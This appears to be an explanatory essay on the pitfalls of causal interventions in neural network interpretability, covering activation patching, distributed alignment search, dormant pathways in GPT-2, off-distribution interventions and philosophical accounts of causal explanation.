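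We can also describe this network by p = h₁ + h₂ and q = h₁ − h₂, which makes the output p − q + h₃. In ordinary runs p and q are equal, so their effects cancel, but the patch raises p to 5 and leaves q at 1. On Woodward's definition, p is a direct cause of the output, because changing it while q and h₃ stay fixed changes the output. But p alone doesn't explain why larger inputs ordinarily give larger outputs, since q always rises with it.

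### A dormant pathway in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 Small, using sentences such as "Then, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to". Earlier research had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and that heads in later layers use this signal to copy the other name. An MLP layer sits between these two groups of heads. It expands a vector into a longer list of activations and then compresses it again, and it seemed to contribute little to the task.

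The researchers used distributed alignment search to find one direction in the MLP layer's activations and one in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. They patched each direction between sentences that differed only in the order of the names, to try to make the model choose the repeated name. They measured how much the patch reduced the model's preference for the correct name, measured in log odds, and how often it changed the answer.

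| What they patched | Reduction in preference | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| All of the MLP layer's activations | −8% | 0.0% |
| The direction found in the MLP layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| The direction found in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without the part that the main copying heads ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |

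Patching the whole MLP layer slightly strengthened the preference for the correct name, while patching a single direction in the layer removed nearly half of that preference. Most of that reduction depended on the disconnected part of the direction, which can't affect the output by itself. The layer compresses 3,072 activations into 768 numbers, so changes in at least 2,304 dimensions don't affect later layers.

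The direction worked on names and sentence templates that the search had not used, so it was not merely fitted to the search examples. The researchers also found a direction with a stronger effect after they replaced the MLP layer's weights with random ones, so the search can succeed even when the layer has learned nothing about the task.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar pattern with facts in GPT2-XL, a larger model. Patching along one direction could make it output that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, but the effect disappeared when they removed the direction's disconnected part or patched the whole MLP layer. Other researchers had found that ROME, a method that edits facts by changing one of a model's weight matrices, works even in layers that don't seem to store the fact. Makelov and colleagues' results may explain why. They show that a ROME edit often has nearly the same effect as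 an intervention on one direction, and that this intervention stops working without the direction's disconnected part.

### The reply

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object to calling such directions illusions. They argue that ordinary activations vary in ways that later layers ignore, so a good direction will usually have a disconnected part too.

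Their example is h₃ in the copying network. The output depends only on changes along (0, 2, 1), so removing the disconnected part of h₃'s direction turns (0, 0, 1) into (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching from 5 into 1 with this shorter vector gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the test meant to detect illusions rejects the direction that carries the signal.

This result depends on not rescaling the vector to length 1. With rescaling, which Makelov and colleagues' code does, the patch adds (0, 1.6, 0.8) and gives an output of 5, so h₃ passes, although Wu and colleagues say rescaling would make its result worse. But the supposedly illusory direction also passes, because its connected part lies along (0, 2, 1) too. Without rescaling, the illusory direction gives 2.6 and looks better than h₃. Wu and colleagues are therefore right that the test can't separate the two directions in this network, though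 not for the reason they give. The test can be more informative in GPT-2, where later layers receive 768 numbers from the MLP layer instead of one.

Makelov and colleagues call the distinction artificial in the small network, because rotating the coordinates lets the illusory direction take over h₃'s role. They think the distinction is harder to call artificial in GPT-2, where the new coordinates would have to mix activations from the MLP layer and the residual stream.

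Wu and colleagues also question the evidence from real models. They treat an interchange intervention accuracy of 4.2% as a failure to find anything, and contrast it with about 85% in their own study of Alpaca, another language model. A large percentage fall in preference can also leave the answer unchanged. For example, the preference is halved if the probability of the correct name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, but that name is still the more probable one.

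In GPT-2, though, the correct name would on average remain the more likely answer after the patch. The model's average preference for that name corresponds to odds of about 33 to 1, and reducing that preference by 46.7% would bring the odds down to about 6 to 1. Makelov and colleagues point out that three components with this effect would be enough to change the answer. The patch had a real effect, but the experiment gives little reason to doubt a study that reports 85% accuracy.

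The criticism of the experiment with facts is stronger. Makelov and colleagues searched for a separate direction for each pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Such a direction may only make the network give the other answer in the pair. Wu and colleagues doubt that it would work on other facts.

When they repeated the experiment with names, they got results close to the original ones, with about 70% accuracy in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP layer. Both groups therefore accept that distributed alignment search can find a direction the model uses, and that the MLP layer ordinarily does little here. They disagree about whether to call the direction in the MLP layer an illusion or a fact about the network's geometry, and about how often such directions would mislead anyone.

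### Harmless and harmful divergence

The patched state (3, 2, 1) is off-distribution because h₂ is zero on every input. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show that common interventions often produce such states. They studied three operations on language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters: adding the average difference between two groups of activations, replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and patching with a version of distributed alignment search. In each case, the altered activations differed more from ordinary ones than two comparable sets of ordinary activations differed from each other.

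They also prove that, in most cases, patching individual activations will eventually produce a state outside the ordinary range. Suppose a layer has two activations and its ordinary states fill a circle of radius 1 around the origin. Both (1, 0) and (0, 1) are ordinary, but patching the first activation of (1, 0) into (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is about 1.41 from the origin and so outside the circle. Patching is guaranteed to stay within the ordinary range only if every combination of the activations' ordinary values already occurs. This condition is stricter than independent fixability, which requires only that the combinations be possible.

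An intervention that moves activations outside their ordinary range can be harmless. Later layers may be unaffected by the change, or may depend only on whether an activation is positive, so that it doesn't matter if a patch sets it to 5 in a context where it is normally 2. Whether the change is harmful also depends on the researcher's claim, since how the patch works may not matter to someone who only wants to control the output rather than learn how the network normally produces it.

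Grant and colleagues construct a small network in which the difference matters. Four activations feed three units, each of which outputs zero unless its input is positive. If the units' outputs add up to more than zero, the network assigns the input to class A, and otherwise to class B. Each class has two kinds of input, and the researchers add the average difference between the classes to the class B states:

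| State | Outputs of the three units | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Class A, first kind | (0.25, 0, 0) | 0.25 |
| Class A, second kind | (0, 0.5, 0) | 0.5 |
| Class B, either kind | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| Class B, first kind, plus the difference | (0, 0, 0.5) | 0.5 |
| Class B, second kind, plus the difference | (0.25, 0, 0) | 0.25 |

The network assigns both altered states to class A, as the researcher would have predicted. But it assigns one of them through the third unit, which is inactive on every ordinary input. Grant and colleagues call this sort of divergence "pernicious" because it seems to confirm a hypothesis about the network through a mechanism that the network doesn't ordinarily use.

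They suggest moving an altered state to the nearest mixture of ordinary class A states. This silences the third unit and brings the total back to zero. But it also cancels the success in the last row, which came from a unit that class A inputs do use. Both altered states move to the midpoint between the two kinds of class A state, and the network doesn't assign that midpoint to class A. A mixture of ordinary states can itself be off-distribution, so this safeguard can reject good results as well as bad ones.

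Some side effects appear only in other contexts. In an extended version of the network, a context variable can push the answer to a third class, C. On ordinary inputs the variable must exceed 1.25 to do this, but after the patch that activates the third unit, 0.75 is enough. A researcher who tested only low values of the variable would miss this change. This is one reason to heed Joshi and colleagues' warning that a result may not hold on new prompts.

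Grant and colleagues reduce divergence by penalizing distributed alignment search for moving activations away from ordinary states that have the intended values. A small penalty made the altered activations in a 7-billion-parameter model more like ordinary ones without lowering accuracy. In a small artificial task, training with the penalty alone reduced the divergence from 0.032 to 0.007, and the directions it found also worked better on classes that the search had not used. Grant and colleagues note that smaller divergence doesn't rule out active hidden pathways.

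### Planting hidden pathways

In a real network, nobody knows in advance which successful patches rely on a hidden pathway. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) therefore planted such pathways in four language models, from GPT-2 Small with 124 million parameters to Qwen2.5-7B. The pathways were inactive on every test sentence but could become active when an intervention pushed a later layer slightly outside its ordinary range. Liu and Chen could then switch the pathways off to check whether each successful intervention had depended on them.

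The experiments used two tasks. In one, the model chooses "he" or "she" after a phrase such as "The king from Paris said that". In the other, it chooses "is" or "are" after a phrase such as "The keys near the cabinet".

On the pronoun task, patches that succeeded through a planted pathway tended to produce states closer to ordinary ones than genuine successes did. This makes distance from ordinary states a poor test for suspicious successes on that task. In pairs containing one success of each kind, distance to the nearest ordinary state correctly identified the one that relied on a planted pathway only 21–46% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Liu and Chen suggest that the pathways let small changes alter the decision, whereas genuine successes often need larger ones.

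Their own method forces each unit in the later layers back into the range it has on ordinary inputs with the same answer, and measures how much of the model's preference disappears. When the planted pathways drove individual units outside their ordinary ranges, this method ranked the pairs correctly 82–100% of the time. It did much worse (39–70% in the three larger models) when every unit stayed within its range and only the combination was abnormal, like one switch on and one off in the caretaker's room.

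Liu and Chen also tested whether distributed alignment search would use the planted pathways. On the pronoun task, when the pathways drove units outside their ranges, 81–100% of the search's successes relied mainly on them. On the task with "is" and "are", the share was 0.2–7% in GPT-2 and 47–76% in Qwen2.5-7B. These percentages depend partly on how strong and accessible Liu and Chen made the pathways, so they don't measure how often the search goes wrong in an unmodified model. In GPT-2, penalizing abnormal activity in later layers reduced the share on the pronoun task from nearly all successes to under 5%.

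In the unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions relied heavily on units outside their ordinary ranges. Liu and Chen then made the search avoid the direction it had originally found and the main directions in which the activations vary. When they excluded only one of these main directions, the search still succeeded 2,232 times in Pythia-6.9B, and none of these successes looked suspicious. In Qwen2.5-7B, 49 of 154 such successes on the task with "is" and "are" looked suspicious. They call these 49 only candidates, because there was no planted pathway to switch off.

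These results leave the dispute partly open. Makelov and colleagues were right that a search can exploit a hidden pathway if there is one. The low rates in unmodified models give some support to Wu and colleagues' doubts about how often this happens, but the check has two large gaps. First, it caught 80–94% of the misleading successes when the planted pathways pushed units outside their ranges, but at most 2.6% when each unit stayed within its range and only the combination was abnormal. Second, Liu and Chen intervened on the residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues already thought the problem less likely, and not inside MLP layers, where they had found it.

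Sutter, Yao and colleagues also found evidence of a related problem, "parasite features", in unmodified models. Unlike the direction in GPT-2's MLP layer, these features can have an effective part that isn't dormant, so checking only for abnormal activity could miss them.

### Changing one property and leaving others alone

An intervention can have the intended effect and still change other things. In 2024, Jing Huang and colleagues introduced RAVEL, a benchmark that tests for this using facts about entities such as cities. Suppose a researcher patches the supposed "country" feature from Tokyo into a run about Paris. The model should output that Paris is in Japan, but its answers about other attributes, such as the language spoken there, should stay the same. RAVEL averages the scores for these two requirements. In tests on Llama2-7B, the best method was a version of distributed alignment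 search trained to meet both at once.

A high score shows that the researcher can change the model's output about one attribute without changing its output about the others tested. A low score is harder to interpret. The directions for country and language may overlap, in which case the patch is fat-handed. But the model may also compute the language from the country, in which case a surgical intervention on the country should change the language too. RAVEL would count this as a failure of isolation, although the change in language would be an effect of the country and not a side effect of the patch.

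Marc Canby and colleagues (2025) ask similar questions about interventions that use probes to change a property in a model's activations. They call an intervention complete if it fully changes the target property, and selective if it leaves other properties alone. They measure both with separately trained probes and define reliability as the harmonic mean of the two. Every method they tested involved a trade-off between completeness and selectivity, and non-linear interventions were almost always more reliable than linear ones.

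The harmonic mean of completeness and selectivity is better than their ordinary average if the aim is to explain the effect of one property, because a large effect is of little use when several properties have changed. An intervention that does nothing has a completeness of 0 and a selectivity of 1, so its ordinary average is 0.5 but its harmonic mean is 0. With a completeness of 0.9 and a selectivity of 0.3, the ordinary average is 0.6 and the harmonic mean is 0.45.

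However, these scores depend on the probes. If positive reviews in the training data are usually long, a probe for sentiment may partly detect length. An intervention that changed only sentiment might then look incomplete, and one that also changed length might look better than it is. Probes can also detect information in the activations that later layers may not use.

### Causes that an ablation misses

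Intervening on a component can also leave the output unchanged even when that component is a cause. In a 2024 paper on missed causes and ambiguous effects, Aaron Mueller argues that this happens when several causes are each enough to produce the same effect. Suppose a model gives the right answer if either component A or component B is active, and both are active. Ablating either one alone doesn't change the answer because the other is still active, so a researcher who ablated one component at a time would wrongly conclude that neither mattered.

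In other cases, B is a backup that becomes active only when A fails. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) cites the "hydra effect", in which ablating a component that seemed important does not change a model's behaviour because other pathways produce the same result. Here the ablation of A is surgical, and it causes B to become active.

Woodward's definition of a direct cause doesn't have this problem, because it allows the researcher to hold B fixed at any value. With B held at zero, ablating A changes the answer. The practical difficulty is knowing which components to hold fixed. A hundred components form 4,950 pairs, and some backups may involve more than two components.

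Testing parts of a network one at a time can miss effects that they produce together. Wu and colleagues searched each attention head in layer 8 of GPT-2 for a direction that carries the position of the repeated name, and got an accuracy of zero for every head. But removing head 6 or head 10 from the full set reduced accuracy more than removing any other head. Those two heads together reached less than 20%, and accuracy increased as the researchers added more. The heads don't seem to be backups for one another, since no single head was enough. They work together, and patching one of them changes too little.

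Mueller also points out that causal dependence in networks need not be transitive. Suppose that changing a word raises an activation from 3 to 5, and that the output depends only on whether this activation is positive. The word affects the activation, and the activation affects the output, because setting the activation to −1 would change the output. But changing the word doesn't change the output, because the activation stays positive. A researcher who tested each link separately and then joined them would describe a path that makes no difference to the output on these inputs.

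### Comparing with a random network

Méloux and colleagues take their title from a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because the researchers had run many statistical tests without correcting for the number of tests.

In a similar demonstration, Méloux and colleagues ran BERT, a language model, with random weights on 300 sentences from film reviews. Several of the main directions of variation in its activations were correlated with whether the review was positive, and a simple probe could predict this better than chance.

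The comparison with the salmon is inexact because no information about the photographs could have reached the fish's brain, whereas a random network's activations depend on the words of the review. A probe might therefore have found real information about sentiment that the network had never learned to use. In that case, correcting for the number of tests wouldn't help, because the correlation would be genuine, but it wouldn't show that training had given the network a concept of sentiment.

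Méloux and colleagues recommend running the same analysis on the trained network and on copies with random weights. If a hypothetical probe were 80% accurate on the trained network and 70% accurate on the random ones, only the extra 10 percentage points would be evidence of something the network learned in training. In their probing tests, this comparison removed some false discoveries and made the remaining effects substantially smaller.

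The control is less simple for interventions because a completely random model can't do the task, so there may be no behaviour for a patch to change. Makelov and colleagues avoided this by randomising a single MLP layer in a working model, which makes their result so informative about that layer. Passing either version of the test is only a first step, which Méloux and colleagues call "a very low bar", because a trained network can have a dormant pathway that a random one lacks.

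### Correlation, overlap and abnormal states

A probe for sentiment can also detect length because the two are correlated in the reviews. Texts that break this correlation, such as short positive reviews, would reveal the problem. Steering "December" can also raise the readout for "Christmas" because their directions overlap. New texts wouldn't change the overlap, but the researcher can subtract the unwanted part. A patch can activate a unit that is silent on all ordinary inputs because it moves the activations outside their normal range. The researcher can detect this only by examining the later layers as well as the place where she intervened. A low score on RAVEL could have any of these causes, or none of them if the other attribute really depends on the target.

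The effect of patching along the direction in GPT-2's MLP layer depended on three conditions. The direction's disconnected part was correlated with the order of the names, so the patch had a difference to transfer. The direction also overlapped with both the disconnected part and the nearly dormant part, so the patch could transfer that difference from one to the other. The nearly dormant part then took values outside its normal range, which affected later layers.

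Missed causes have a different source. A backup component can hide another component's effect even if the two are uncorrelated, their directions are at right angles, and every activation stays within its normal range. The finding that the random network appears to encode sentiment doesn't depend on an intervention.

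## Weaker conditions under which correlated variables can explain

A researcher who can't usefully change two features separately may still be able to cite them in an explanation. Suppose she finds a direction for "French text" and another for "accented letters" in one layer of a language model, and the cosine between them is 0.8. On a question in English, the readouts along both directions are 0. She adds 5 units along the French direction, which also raises the accent readout by 5 × 0.8 = 4, and the model answers in French. She would like to say that it did so because she raised its French feature.

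The two readouts are independently fixable, but the edits that separate them are larger, and in this case they make the model write nonsense:

| Edit | Size | French readout | Accent readout | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | English |
| Add 5 units of the French direction | 5 | 5 | 4 | French |
| Raise the French readout alone | 8.3 | 5 | 0 | Nonsense |
| Raise the accent readout alone | 6.7 | 0 | 4 | Nonsense |

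She can't tell from the nonsense which readout mattered. It also means that the usual relation between the readouts and the language of the answer breaks down when she separates the readouts this far. An explanation that cites the readouts as two factors therefore fails the repaired version of Hausman's requirement, which is that the relation must still hold when the factors are changed separately. An explanation that cites only the French readout ignores a possible confounder.

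### Choosing new variables

She could describe the same activations with different variables, for example by keeping the French direction and replacing the accent direction with the part of it at right angles to French. Her original edit then changes the first variable by 5 and the second by 0. Or she could keep the accent direction and replace the French direction with the part of it at right angles to the accent direction. The same edit then changes the accent variable by 4 and the other by 3.

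Suppose she tries those last two changes one at a time. The model still answers in English after either change alone, and answers in French only after both. On the second description, two causes work together to produce the French answer. One cause is enough on the first description, because the separate changes raise the French readout to 3.2 and 1.8, the original edit raises it to 5, and the model may switch languages somewhere between 3.2 and 5.

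Both pairs of variables meet Hausman's requirement, at least for moderate changes, and she can use either pair to predict what further edits will do. She can't use either to learn whether French or accents mattered, because the answer depends on whether she defines the overlap between the directions as French, as in the first description, or as accents, as in the second. Dong has a similar worry about contested concepts such as race, where a simplified variable may not be the one researchers wanted to study.

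We can't use independence to choose between the two descriptions, which limits Woodward's advice to look for statistically independent variables. He has other criteria, such as whether people can actually measure and manipulate a variable, and he thinks that once we have chosen causal explanation as our aim, the system determines which variables serve it well. Franklin-Hall replies that interventionism, as it stands, has no effective constraints on the choice of variables. Others are content for causal claims to depend on that choice. Woodward's 2003 definition of a contributing cause was relative to a set of variables, and he removed this relativity in 2008. *Variable relativity of causation is good* (2022) defends the earlier version and describes interventionism as having the pragmatic goal of defining concepts that help people reason about manipulation.

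Standard methods of causal inference leave the choice to the researcher, because they start from variables that someone has already defined. Even "French text" needs a definition that settles whether an English menu offering crème brûlée counts. Two researchers who disagree will label their examples differently and may find different directions.

Someone who uses an unsupervised method, such as a sparse autoencoder, to find the variables in the activations still faces the decision. She has to choose the training data and constraints such as sparsity, and she will probably judge those constraints by whether they give sensible results in familiar cases. Joshi and colleagues point out that, without further constraints, an autoencoder can reconstruct activations equally well from any invertible mixture of its variables. Reconstruction alone therefore gives no reason to prefer one of the two descriptions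 above to the other.

Some choices can still be better than others. If one definition of French text leads to correct predictions about new edits and another doesn't, that difference is a fact about the model, not about the researcher's taste. Other people can check this only if she publishes her definition and labelled examples as well as her code.

### One joint variable

A simpler response is to treat the two readouts as a single variable, the pair. The explanation is then that the model answered in French because the pair changed from (0, 0) to (5, 4). This meets Hausman's requirement trivially, because it cites only one factor about the layer, and that factor can vary independently of the question the user asked.

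For some purposes the pair is all she needs. Joshi and colleagues suggest that steering may require researchers to identify only the right group of dimensions, while editing a particular piece of knowledge requires them to identify its individual elements. Someone who wants French answers can set the pair to (5, 4) without knowing what each readout contributes. If they want those answers without accents, say for an old display that can't show them, they need to know more than how the pair works as a whole.

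If she gives the pair a single value, such as the average of the readouts, that value is ambiguous. An average of 4.5 could be (5, 4), (4.5, 4.5) or (9, 0), so "set the average to 4.5" is as ambiguous as "raise total cholesterol by 10", and LeRoy would say that its effect is not implementation-neutral. She could remove the ambiguity by requiring the accent readout always to be 0.8 times the French one.

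*The Causal Information Bottleneck and Optimal Causal Variable Abstractions* (2024) defends rules of this kind. The effect of a change in temperature on the particles in a room may depend on the type of radiator, because temperature existed before anyone modelled it and has its own ways of affecting particles. A summary variable we invent has no such ways of its own, so we can decide how setting it will set the variables it summarises, as long as we apply the rule consistently.

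That defence is reasonable for a control dial the researcher built herself. It doesn't help if she thinks "French text" is a feature the model learned in training, since such a feature is more like temperature. The model may respond differently to (5, 4) and (4.5, 4.5) whatever rule she adopts.

### Only states that ordinary inputs produce

She could also limit her claim to the pairs of readouts that ordinary text produces. Suppose these are always close to (0, 0) or (5, 4). She would then claim that moving from the first pair to the second changes the answer from English to French. The nonsense in the table would be irrelevant, because ordinary text never gives readouts of (5, 0) or (0, 4).

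Scientists often accept restrictions like this. Dong's example is biodiversity, which tends to correlate with stability in ecosystems. Two habitats can be equally diverse but differ in how their species interact, so increasing diversity may not make an ecosystem more stable. But among ecosystems with roughly similar interactions, diversity may be a well-defined cause of stability.

The restricted claim does without Hausman's requirement for the two readouts, and as a result it can't identify which of them matters. "The model answers in French exactly when the French readout is above 2.5" and "the model answers in French exactly when the accent readout is above 2" give the same predictions for both ordinary pairs. More varied text might distinguish the two rules. If French typed without accents on an English keyboard gives readouts of (5, 1) and the model still answers in French, then the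 second rule is wrong. The restriction is therefore a serious limitation only when ordinary inputs vary little.

What counts as "ordinary" also depends on which inputs the researcher collects. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) makes a related point. In its model of a network, a fixed input and a fixed intervention always give the same output, so chance comes only from sampling the inputs and interventions. If a researcher reports that her edit works on 95% of prompts, that figure depends on her sample as well as on the model, and users who write different prompts may see a different rate.

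She also has to check more than the two readouts. After the edit, both have values that are normal for French text, but the rest of the layer still comes from an English question, so the whole state may be one that no text would produce.

### The effect of the edit itself

The safest causal claim a researcher can make doesn't mention features. She can say that adding 5 units of a certain vector to a certain layer made the model answer in French. The edit and the prompt easily meet Hausman's requirement, because she can add 2 units or 5 with any question. She can also plot how the share of French answers changes with the amount added. The cosine of 0.8 doesn't matter for this claim, because the change in the accent readout is an effect of the edit and not a competing cause.

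This follows Holland's view that only treatments can be causes. As Dong understands him, a treatment is something we can define and manipulate independently of the subject, while an attribute is part of what the subject is, and we can't change it without changing the subject's other characteristics. Adding a list of numbers is a treatment, and having a high French readout is an attribute. Dong thinks the view is too restrictive, because mass, chemical composition and many other attributes have well-defined effects, and scientists have good ways of discovering them.

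A further problem for neural networks is that the effect of an edit can't explain a reply the model gives without one. When a user writes in French and the model replies in French, nobody has added anything to the layer. To draw a conclusion about that reply from the edit, the researcher has to assume that French text changes the activations in much the same way as her edit does, which is again an assumption about features.

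Joshi and colleagues say that steering identifies a "control handle", which is a weaker result than showing that the model represents the concept. They would want the direction to work on other kinds of text, affect only a limited part of the activations, and combine with the model's other computations as a causal abstraction predicts. If the French direction passed these tests, she would have some reason to think that the edit imitates what French text does.

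### A non-causal explanation

Some explanations don't seem to cite causes. Leonhard Euler showed that nobody could walk through Königsberg and cross each of its bridges exactly once, because too many parts of the town had an odd number of bridges. The walk might have been possible with a different layout, but the layout doesn't seem to cause the impossibility. Several philosophers have concluded that X can explain Y whenever Y would have been different if X had been different, whether or not the change in X comes from an intervention.

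Jäntgen (2021), in *Facing asymmetry*, notes that this lets a shadow explain a flagpole's height. She finds that requiring the explaining factors to be independent, as Woodward suggests, doesn't help, because sawing the pole changes the shadow independently of the sun. So she defines a quasi-intervention on X with respect to Y, which must meet the same four conditions as Woodward's intervention, except that they refer to dependence and explanation in general, not only to causation. For example, X must depend on the quasi-intervention but need not be caused by it, so changing the number of dimensions of space in a calculation can count.

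X explains Y if Y depends on changes in X that come about in this way. Ordinary interventions are a special case, so causal explanations still count.

Euler's explanation would fail the third condition, that the quasi-intervention may change Y only by changing X. Someone who rearranges the bridges so that the walk becomes possible has already changed whether it is possible, with no further step. Jäntgen therefore drops the last three conditions when X and Y are mathematically related, and uses one-way implication to determine the direction of explanation. The actual layout of the bridges implies that the walk is impossible, but the impossibility doesn't imply that layout, since many others would also rule out the walk. So the layout explains the impossibility and not the reverse.

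When the values of two variables correspond one to one, each variable explains the other. Jäntgen proposes to accept this symmetry for Kleiber's law, which relates an organism's metabolic rate to its body mass. On one derivation, the law's exponent is d/(d + 1) for organisms with d dimensions, so having three dimensions explains the exponent of 3/4, and the exponent also explains the three dimensions. She says intuitions about such cases are fragile and leaves a proper defence of the symmetry for later work.

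In the French case, her theory can explain why the accent readout rose. The two directions fix a ratio of 0.8 units of accents for every unit of French, and the rise in the accent readout is the amount the researcher adds times this ratio. Many other pairs of directions have the same ratio, so the directions explain the ratio and not the other way round. Hausman's requirement doesn't rule out this explanation, because the researcher can change the amount she adds without changing the directions.

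But if we describe the directions only by the angle between them, about 37 degrees, the angle and the ratio correspond one to one, and each explains the other. The direction of an explanation then depends on how much detail we include, which is odd. Jäntgen recognises this feature of her theory and leaves open whether it is plausible.

Jäntgen's exemption doesn't cover the explanation the researcher wanted. It applies when the explaining variable and the explained variable are mathematically related. In the French case, the mathematically related variables are the French readout and the accent readout, which are both possible explanations of the answer's language. All four conditions therefore still apply to the French readout and the language of the answer, and the researcher's edit violates the last two if the accent readout also affects the answer.

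Even if a network is only a calculation, its answer follows mathematically from the activations of the whole layer, not from the French readout alone, so the exemption doesn't apply to the readout. Applying it anyway would remove the conditions that distinguish the French readout from anything that merely rises with it.

Jäntgen mentions that constitutive explanations, which explain a thing by what makes it up, also fail her third condition, and that further exemptions might cover them. Such an exemption would face the same difficulty here.

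### Matching the claim to the evidence

The researcher can keep several of these explanations at once, provided she says which one her evidence supports. Joshi and colleagues sort claims by Pearl's three levels, which concern associations, the effects of interventions, and what would have happened in a particular case. Evidence at one level doesn't support claims at the next, and they argue that findings fail to generalise when researchers overlook this. For the French case, the claims might look like this:

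| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| French text is detectable in this layer | Activations on labelled texts |
| The edit makes the model answer in French on prompts like these | Runs with and without the edit on a sample of such prompts |
| Without the edit, the model would have answered this question in English | A second run on the same question |
| The French feature made the model answer in French | Edits or texts that separate French from accents |

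In a pilot study of 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues found that about half of the 186 claims they examined could be read as stronger than the evidence for them. They judged the strength of a claim mainly by its verb, and researchers may use a word like "encodes" loosely, so the study measures possible overstatement.

They also say that claims about what would have happened on a particular prompt are largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. This seems too pessimistic about the third row of the table. If the model always chooses the most probable next word, the researcher can run the same question again without the edit and see what it answers. The fourth row is harder, because she has to specify what it would mean to change only the French feature before she can use a rerun to find out what would have happened.

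*What Would Falsify It?* (2026) similarly distinguishes between a variable that is present in a model, one to which a method attributes an effect, one that researchers can perturb, and one that the model causally uses. It calls for controls specific to the variable in question, not only a check that something changed.

In the French case, a direction for Spanish text would be a good control. Suppose its cosine is also 0.8 with the accent direction, and 0.64 with the French one. Adding 5 units of it raises the accent readout to 4, as the French edit did, but raises the French readout only to 3.2. The researcher can write down each hypothesis's prediction beforehand. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) similarly lists the answers a variable can produce and specifies which one an intervention should yield. If the accent readout alone selects the language, both edits should give the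 same language. If the model answers in Spanish after the Spanish edit, the accent readout can't explain why the first answer was in French rather than Spanish.

It might still help explain why neither answer was in English. She could test this with a direction for Indonesian, which hardly uses accents. If the model answers in Indonesian while the accent readout stays at 0, it can switch from English without a rise in accents, although switching to French might still require one.
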